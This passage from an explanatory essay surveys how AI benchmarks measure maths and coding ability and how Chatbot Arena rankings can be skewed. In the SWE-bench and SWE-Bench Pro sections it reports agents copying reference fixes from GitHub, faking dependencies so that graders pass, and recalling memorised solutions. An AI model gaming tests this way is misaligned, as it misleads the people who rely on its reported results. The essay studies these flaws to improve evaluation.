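Scores then rose much faster than forecasters expected. The writer Benjamin Todd recalls in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that he predicted 32% by the end of 2026, a more optimistic forecast than most. Models reached 94% by September.

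### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem has no published answer, so a model can't have memorised one. (A model could have memorised the answers to software benchmarks built from old bug reports, because the fixes are public.) An open problem also has no test set to overfit, since it needs solving only once. Related results and methods will be in the training data, but human mathematicians build on those too.

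On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a prize of $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On November 20, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a stronger result, a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup without any outside force. Terence Tao discusses it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

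The September proof also led to a dispute over credit. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced the model. Even if Buckmaster is right, the model did not copy a finished answer, but the case would show that ideas can reach a developer before anyone publishes them.

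Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced another proof on the same day in November. "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis," he wrote in a statement that Yates (2026) quotes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a known estimate.

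Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). This check is far stricter than comparing final numbers, but a proof can pass it and still prove the wrong statement. Yates notes that experts therefore have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the Riemann hypothesis. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers the next day. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library endorsed it as a proof of the classical conjecture.

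There is no version that people can read. Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

### Current models and earlier scores

These proofs settle one part of the argument that began with GSM8K. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, stressing "new" to exclude memorised solutions. Current AI systems meet that definition, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis needs a great many correct steps that nobody had written down before.

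The proofs don't show how reliably a single model reasons when someone asks it an ordinary question. OpenAI used thousands of agents. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof, starting from a simpler setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Nobody can calculate an accuracy rate from successes on open problems either, because nobody publishes a full list of the problems that AI systems tried and failed to solve.

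The success of 2026 models doesn't explain why GSM8K scores rose in 2023 and 2024, or show that Phi-2 or GPT-4 reasoned well, because the newer models are different systems with different training. GSM1k is still the best evidence about the earlier models. The leading ones scored about as well on it as on GSM8K, while many smaller ones scored a few points lower. It remains unclear how much of the rest of the rise came from practice on word problems and how much from a broader ability to reason. To find out, researchers would have to give the models of 2021 to 2024 the same practice and then test them on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

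## SWE-bench and software engineering

SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023, was built to represent everyday software maintenance, where someone reads a complaint about a program, finds the cause in a large body of code and corrects it without breaking anything else. Programmers can usually fix a bug in several ways, so SWE-bench grades an AI system's fix by running the repaired program rather than comparing the fix with a stored one.

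### From bug report to task

SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. These projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where anyone can report a problem by opening an "issue". A developer with a solution submits a "pull request", a proposed set of changes to the code. It often includes new tests, which are short programs that check whether the code now behaves as it should. The project's maintainers review the pull request and merge it into the code if they approve.

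According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the process works like this:

1. The benchmark's makers pick an issue that a merged pull request resolved, and restore the code to its state just before the fix.
2. They split the pull request into the fix and the tests, and hide both.
3. They run the project's tests with and without the fix. Some fail without it and pass with it, and these show whether the bug is gone. Others pass both times, and these show whether the rest of the program still works.
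4. An agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files) receives the text of the issue and the old code, and makes its changes.
5. The grader runs both groups of tests. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

One task comes from SymPy, an algebra library. A user reported that a function crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test runs the function on that expression and checks the result, so any working repair will pass.

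A task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, is much less fair. A user reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The developers decided to retire the setting, and the hidden test requires a warning in the exact words they chose in the pull request discussion, which the agent can't see. An agent that made the setting work, as the user seemed to be asking, would fail.

OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid fix. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either measure, or flagged another serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. Of all the tasks reviewed, 61.1% were flagged for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI released 500 of the remaining tasks in August 2024 as SWE-bench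 Verified.

With the same harness, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Verified has a larger share of quick tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the original benchmark understated what models could do.

### The February 2026 audit

AI companies soon began to report SWE-bench Verified scores with each new model. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the review found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

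The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a narrow test, which accepts only one way of writing the fix. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the issue is a request for diagrams that take account of type hints (notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds). The original developer wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests load it by that name, which does not appear in the issue. If an agent solves the problem without a function of that name, the tests stop with an error before they check anything.

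Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for things that the task description leaves out. One SymPy pull request fixed three faults in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task description mentions only one of them, that the function misses the root 0, but the hidden tests cover all three. Models often fixed that fault and failed the tests for the other two.

Of the 138 tasks, 59.4% is 82, or 16.4% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, a system relying on skill alone could score at most 83.6%. The best model was already within 2.7 points, or about 14 tasks, of that limit.

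This ceiling is approximate because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks and a model might guess a name like `get_annotation`. But scores soon went well past it. The claim-checking site Lenz quotes a table from April 2026 in which Claude Mythos Preview scores 93.9%, or about 470 tasks. Even if it solved all 418 tasks outside the faulty group, it must also have passed about 50 of the 82 faulty ones. A stronger model may be better at inferring how a project's developers would have solved a task, but it could also have memorized their fixes.

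### Fixes from memory

OpenAI had found signs that its own models were relying on memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new setting called `edit_only` in Django, a framework for building websites, but the issue doesn't explicitly ask for it. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django added it in about version 4.1 or 4.2. The model probably learned this from Django's release notes, so it need not have seen the benchmark. A programmer who knew later versions of Django would have the same advantage, but nobody has it when working on a program whose next version doesn't exist yet.

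OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they remembered. Each model reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for that. OpenAI published examples but no count of such tasks, so its results don't show how many points memory added to any model's score.

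OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful gains in real software development. It stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Its conclusion is fair for the last few points of improvement, but the audit provides less evidence about the rise from 33% to 75%. Faulty tests hold scores down, but the same tests were there throughout, so they can't explain an increase. Memorization could explain part of it. OpenAI thought the benchmark had been a strong signal of progress early on.

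### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI had released that benchmark five months earlier. Its paper *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes the benchmark as harder, more varied and more resistant to contamination. The public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. Many of the fixes span several files, and people wrote a detailed specification for each task. In eight months, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

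In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation from five months earlier.

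The best model could score 80.3% even if 30% of the tasks are broken, partly because some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in that category and the engineers 9.4%. If only the other broken tasks were impossible to pass, the maximum score would still be about 75% to 77%, so the model must also have passed some tasks whose tests or instructions should have made it fail.

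*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) fixed 391 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and dropped 89. More than half of the repairs corrected the grading software or the machine set-up. The most common other repair was to add a requirement to the instructions that the tests already enforced. In one such task, an agent has to list the applications on a Mac, and the hidden test expected the name "Sample" where the instructions pointed to "Sample.app". No system passed with the original instructions. Once the instructions mentioned removing the ending, all five systems that the researchers tried passed.

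They never changed a test to suit an instruction. To check their edits to the instructions, they had a second engineer solve the edited task from the text alone, without having seen the original task or its solution. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 tasks that remain, failing four.

Flaws in the benchmark therefore caused most of the best models' failures on SWE-Bench Pro. Scores on the repaired benchmark still don't show how much of the models' success comes from skill, because the original fixes are public and older than the models, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge.

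### Looking up the answer

An agent may also find the fix during the test by searching the project's history. The copies of the code that came with SWE-bench, and later with SWE-Bench Pro, included changes made after the version the agent was asked to fix, and the fix was among them.

Removing the history is not enough if the agent can use the internet. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it had solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of these tasks, so it had often copied fixes that it could have produced itself. The other 114 tasks make up almost 16% of the benchmark, a larger difference than most of those between leading models. The team behind SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair, found that blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures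 into passes. Such copying isn't always so common. When Claude Opus 5 attempted the 642 repaired tasks with internet access, it contacted code-hosting sites in 32 runs and downloaded the task's own project in 25.

Cutting off internet access led to other tricks. A few agents that couldn't download software they needed made a fake version outside the code they were supposed to edit. Their work passed when the grader ran on the machine the agent had used, but failed when the researchers applied only the agent's edits to a clean copy of the project. Grading on a clean copy is now the standard procedure for the repaired benchmark.

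*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing firm, has replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indices. DeepSWE has 113 original tasks whose solutions no project has merged.

### What maintainers would merge

A maintainer might still reject an agent's fix that passes the hidden tests, because the tests cover only some of what the code should do and can't measure whether other people can work with it. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often this happens.

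METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 patches (sets of edits) that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

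Maintainers can be inconsistent when they review patches, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore reports each model's merge rate as a share of that baseline. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%.

On this scale, scores from the hidden tests averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than scores from the maintainers (standard error 2.7). Even after the adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge. Some of the maintainers' objections were about style or the project's conventions. Others were that the patch didn't solve the problem or broke something else, failures the tests were supposed to detect.

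Several of METR's choices affect the size of the gap. It told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. Maintainers also couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human fixes. More importantly, each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers normally revise a pull request after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks better prompting could remove many of the maintainers' objections. The study covers one harness and one benchmark, and newer models might do better.

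METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores (standard error 5.5), a difference that is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. Counting only models that were the best of their time, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores. METR calls these results weak evidence that real usefulness was improving more slowly than the benchmark suggested.

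The same numbers are better evidence that usefulness was improving. On METR's 95 tasks, patches that passed the tests rose from 30 for the oldest model to 63 for the newest, a gain of about 28 percentage points a year. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, or about 18 points a year. Even if the true difference were at the top of its 95% margin, about 20 points a year, the maintainers' scores would still have risen by about 8 points a year. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, but most of the rise in Verified scores during those 15 months probably came with patches that maintainers also liked better.

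METR's results seem to conflict with OpenAI's audit on one point. METR assumed that any patch that failed the tests was bad. To check this, it had maintainers review the 31 failed patches, from 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a patch worth merging. OpenAI, however, found faulty tests or descriptions in more than half of the tasks it examined.

The main reason is that OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are one cause of such failures. The 82 faulty tasks are 59% of that group but only 16% of the whole benchmark. The standards also differed. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task's tests could reject a correct fix, while METR counted a mistake only if the patch the maintainer reviewed was good enough to merge, so a patch that worked but was untidy would not count. In any case, with a sample of 27, the true rate could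 be as high as 19%.

### Graders modelled on code review

METR's maintainers had to read every patch, but several benchmarks released in 2026 try to build such reviewers' judgement into the grader. One is FrontierCode, from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks for it and spent more than 40 hours on each. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes graders that combine ordinary tests with a list of things the maintainer would look for. A solution scores zero if it fails any item on the list that is marked as a blocker.

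One task is to write a function that prints warnings and use it in place of every existing line that prints one. For a warning that runs over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output is identical today, so the solution would have passed ordinary tests. The maintainer still made this a blocker, because if someone later changes where the new function sends its messages, the first line of the warning will be separated from the rest.

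FrontierCode also has ways to avoid the opposite error. A language model can adjust the tests to fit the names an agent chose, which would have prevented the Pylint problem. The grader checks an agent's own tests by running them on the original code, where they should fail if they detect the bug.

In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on the 100 hardest, according to LLM Reference, which took the figure from Cognition's data. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Cognition had revised the benchmark in between. The revised version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, allows the internet use a working programmer would expect, but gives zero to runs that consult a source containing the solution.

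The choice of grader can affect rankings as well as scores. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) presents a benchmark of 100 tasks from 12 projects, half of them private, with short requests like those engineers actually receive. It has two scores. The basic solve rate counts solutions that pass all the tests, and the "tasteful" rate counts only those that also meet standards for things like brevity and fit with the existing code. On the leaderboard from Snorkel AI, three neighbouring models come out in opposite orders on the two scores:

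| Model | Basic solve rate (%) | Tasteful solve rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 44.2 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1 | 16.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 35.8 | 17.9 |

The differences are small for a benchmark of this size, so the order could change on another set of tasks. But at least half of every model's successes fail the stricter standard.

All of these benchmarks still consist of requests to change code, but engineers also have to explain how programs work and write tests for other people's code. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) covers some of this work with 284 tasks on answering questions about code, writing tests, and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

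### Tasks that nobody has solved in public

A model tested on old pull requests may have memorized the fixes. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), engineers from Toptal, a freelancer network, wrote new tasks for real projects they knew well. They were not allowed to use any bug that had already been fixed in public. Of the 100 tasks, 76 stay private. The typical request is 148 words long, and the typical solution changes 471 lines of code, compared with an average of about 17 lines for the human fixes in METR's sample from Verified.

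Each task has a list of criteria with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. A run that scores $c_i$ on each criterion earns

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any gate fails,} \\ \min\left(\sum_i w_i c_i,\ \kappa\right) & \text{if a blocker fails,} \\ \sum_i w_i c_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A gate is a condition the agent must meet to earn any score, such as leaving the project's own tests alone. A blocker is an essential requirement, and failing one caps the score at $\kappa$. For example, an agent that meets criteria worth 0.8 but fails a blocker with a cap of 0.6 earns 0.6. If it also edited the project's tests, and the task has a gate against that, it earns nothing.

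The team tested the graders before testing any models. The engineer's own solution had to score exactly 1, and both the untouched code and a change that only added a comment had to score 0. Nearly half of the tasks also come with control patches, which are sample solutions that the grader must judge correctly:

- Thirty-five tasks have a different but valid solution, which must pass. A narrow test like Pylint's would reject it.
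- Thirty have a solution that cheats, for example by editing the tests or recognising the inputs they use, and it must fail.
- Forty-two have a lazy solution, which must score low.

Seven models each attempted every task five times in October 2026:

| Model | Average score (%) | Runs with full credit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 23.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 | 8.6 |
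| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 | 3.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5 | 3.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2 | 1.0 |

An agent that could only recall published fixes would earn very little on ExpertCrowd-SWE, so the top two models' scores are good evidence of real skill. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 94.9% of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro but earned full credit in fewer than 4% of its runs on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Memory may explain some of that difference, but the ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks are also much larger, and the team picked the final 100 because they were hard for current models. The low scores are therefore partly a result of how the tasks were selected, as they were with WinoGrande.

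The order of the models isn't settled either. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came third of the seven on DeepSWE, less than a point behind the leader, and sixth on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Vrdoljak and colleagues note that the two benchmarks differ in tasks, harness and scoring. More than half of the tasks have no control patches, and no independent judge has yet checked the agents' grades. The team also reports no scores for human engineers, which would show how much of the credit the agents missed was for demands that only the task's author would think of.

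### Speed at work

Better coding systems are meant partly to help programmers finish sooner. METR measured whether they did in early 2025, when the best models were solving 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers had expected it to make them faster.

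The trial's result is compatible with accurate benchmark scores. An agent that fixes half of all small, well-described bugs by itself may still slow down an expert, who has to write the request, check the result and often repair it. METR suggests that its later study of maintainers makes the slowdown a little less surprising.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first. METR (2026) gives the results, where a minus sign means that developers finished sooner with AI:

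| Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later results are consistent with AI having no effect, and METR considers them unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks where AI helped most, and METR thinks the true gain was larger than it measured.

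The first trial may have had the same problem to a lesser degree. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. In the second trial, developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, also couldn't easily say how long a task had taken.

Finishing sooner is less useful if the code causes trouble later. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) therefore argues that studies should follow agents' code after projects merge it and measure how much work it takes to maintain. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracks 26,283 merged pull requests over 90 days. Projects undid pull requests from OpenAI's Codex about half as often as those from humans, and those from Devin about 1.3 times as often. The rates for the other three agents, Copilot, Cursor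 and Claude Code, didn't differ measurably from the rate for humans.

These results are encouraging, but they include only code that had already passed review, so they mostly leave out the patches that METR's maintainers would have rejected. People may also give agents simpler jobs than the ones they do themselves.

### The Bun rewrite

In 2026 the makers of Bun had agents rewrite it in a different programming language, a job far larger than any benchmark task described here. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator (Sumner, 2026), describes the move from Zig to Rust, which took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents translated 535,496 lines in two days, and later work included paired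 reviews and fixing about 1,600 compiler errors (places where the new code broke the rules of Rust).

Bun had a test suite with about a million checks. Willison (2026) puts the cost of the rewrite at an estimated $165,000. The Rust version has been in live use since June 2026. Willison, an independent programmer, confirmed this by searching his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on Bun, and finding the names of 563 Rust files.

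Nobody could have produced the new version of Bun by recalling a stored fix, and it works in real use, outside any benchmark. It is strong evidence that the ability behind the rising scores is real, but weaker evidence about how much faster software development has become in general. Anthropic sells the model that did the work and has owned Bun since December 2025, so Sumner was writing about his employer's product. Failed rewrites also get less publicity, so nobody knows the success rate.

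A rewrite is also unusually well suited to agents. The old program defines what the new one should do, which removes the vagueness that spoiled so many SWE-bench tasks, and agents can check their work against existing tests as often as needed. If a project has few tests, its developers would have to write them first. METR's developers used early-2025 models on tasks of an hour or two in projects they already knew well. Sumner used a model more than a year newer on a job too large for one person to do by hand in 11 days, and he had a million checks to catch its mistakes.

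## Chatbot Arena and the usefulness of assistants

A program can grade repaired code by running it, but it can't measure how good a letter, an explanation or a piece of advice is, so Chatbot Arena uses its visitors as graders. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023, and it is now a company called Arena. By June 2026 Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

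*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how Chatbot Arena works. A visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two models, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so that reputation doesn't sway the result.

### From votes to ratings

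A model's share of wins would make a poor rating, because it depends on which opponents the site happened to choose. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sports rankings. It gives each model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

Arena fits the strengths so that the predicted results match the votes as closely as possible. It then converts them to ratings $R$ on a scale borrowed from chess, where

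$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}.$$

If ties are ignored, a model should win 64% of its battles against one rated 100 points lower. Leads at the top are much smaller. In the week to November 22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1527 points and another Google model tied for 18th with 1490, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. That 37-point lead means voters would prefer the first model about 55% of the time.

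This formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 100 points to every model's rating wouldn't change any prediction, so a rating of 1527 shows how a model compares with the others, not how useful it is. Voters' expectations can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that voters have become harder to please, and this can be checked because many models on the site are fixed versions.

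Many people cite the Chatbot Arena ranking as a general measure of language model quality. The target problem is something like usefulness as an assistant. Visitors ask their own questions, so developers can't overfit to a fixed test set as they could have with ImageNet's 50,000 pictures, but they can still learn what voters like.

### Private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data on about 2 million battles and 243 models. It found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants of a model on the site under code names, then made only one variant and its score public. Meta tested 27 variants in the months before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten private models on the site in the same period. The researchers identified the variants by asking each anonymous model who had made it, so the counts are approximate. Most of the researchers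 worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

Picking the best of many scores raises the published score even if the variants don't differ at all. Suppose that 27 variants all have a true rating of 1400, and that luck in the votes gives each measured rating a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best measured rating will on average be

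$$1400 + 10 \times m_{27} \approx 1400 + 10 \times 2.00 = 1420,$$

where $m_{27}$ is the expected value of the largest of 27 draws from a standard normal distribution. Any one variant has about a 2% chance of scoring at least 20 points too high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 46%.

A standard error of 10 points is realistic for a new model's rating. With $n$ votes against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are known, the standard error is about $347/\sqrt{n}$, which is 10 points after 1,200 votes. An extra 20 points would raise a model's win rate against an equally rated opponent from 50% to only about 53%. But in the November 2026 ranking, the same gain would have moved the model in joint 18th place to between fifth and seventh.

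The example also assumes that the company publishes the score from testing and that nobody votes on the model again. In practice, people keep voting after a model is released. If a model had 1,200 votes in testing and then collects 12,000 more, its 20-point head start shrinks to about two points.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores didn't show a real difference. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can pick the higher-scoring copy moves ahead of four other models by luck.

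Arena first defended its policy by saying that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison objected that the company can still see every variant's score before choosing which to release. In its longer reply, Arena estimated that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives about 14 for 50 equal variants with 3,000 votes each, so the two sides roughly agree on the size of this effect. Arena also denied favouring anyone and pointed out that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues had found no private models from academic labs.

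Arena and the researchers disagree more about a simulation in which the variants differ in quality. The first version of the paper estimated the gain from private testing at about 100 points, and Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. The revised version simulates battles and finds a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, although one line in its summary of findings still gives about 100 points for ten variants. A 50-point gain from 20 variants would require the measured ratings to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes per variant, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of only about six, so most of the gain has to come from variants that voters actually prefer.

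Arena's technical comments, *Feedback on Figure 7*, call this part legitimate because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is fair if the chosen variant wins because it is more useful. But some variants may win because voters like their tone or length, and more votes won't correct that advantage, because new voters will like the same things.

### Training on Arena conversations

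Developers also learn from the conversations. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt the site sends to it, and each private variant brings in more prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) had received a combined 29.7%.

Arena disputed an earlier figure of 8.8% for open-source models. That figure left out open-weight models such as Llama, and Arena put the share of all open models at 40.9%. The revised paper counts open-source and open-weight models separately, and their shares add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also says it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because this improves the site for users.

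Training on old conversations helps a model with new ones partly because prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. To estimate how much the data could help, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

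| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard (%) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while MMLU scores fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. Arena answered that the experiment doesn't apply to its leaderboard, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and no human votes. ArenaHard's rankings of existing models match Arena's closely (a correlation of 98.6%), but they may not match as well for a model trained on Arena conversations. *Style Outweighs Substance* also found that automatic judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well models behave.

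The flat MMLU scores are weaker evidence of overfitting than they look. MMLU mostly tests academic and professional knowledge, and a model could become much better at helping people write or plan without learning any new facts. The experiment makes it likely that Arena data improves answers to Arena-style prompts. The researchers would have to test the three copies on conversations from elsewhere, with human judges, to find out whether the improvement is specific to Arena.

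### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its announcement, which Willison quotes, gave an Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. This put it in second place, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that Meta had optimised this version for conversation and that it was not the one people could download.

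LMArena, as the site was then called, added the public version a few days later. By April 12 that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to tighten its own rules.

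The two rankings allow a very direct comparison because the same site rated two versions of the same model in the same month. People did prefer the experimental version's answers, so the rating was accurate for that version and wrong only as a description of the product. Other tests also suggest that the public version ranks lower than second. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* puts it 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time on an index that combines many benchmarks.

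Private testing and customisation probably both contributed to the second-place ranking, but the published evidence doesn't show how much each added. It also doesn't show whether the experimental version was more useful than the public one or just more pleasant to read.

### Length and formatting

In August 2024, Arena's own researchers tried to measure how much the look of an answer affects votes. Many users had wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features of each answer to the rating model: its length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The probability that model A beats model B becomes

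$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\beta$ is a model's strength on a logarithmic scale, $z$ contains the differences in style between the two answers, and $\gamma$ measures how much each difference sways voters. The length difference is

$$z_{\text{length}} = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}.$$

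Dividing by the total makes 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one.

For example, suppose two models give equally good answers, but A writes 600 words and B writes 200. The length difference is 0.5. If $\gamma$ for length were 0.4, A would win with probability $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%. An ordinary rating would place A about 35 points above B. Their adjusted ratings would be equal, because A's whole advantage comes from length.

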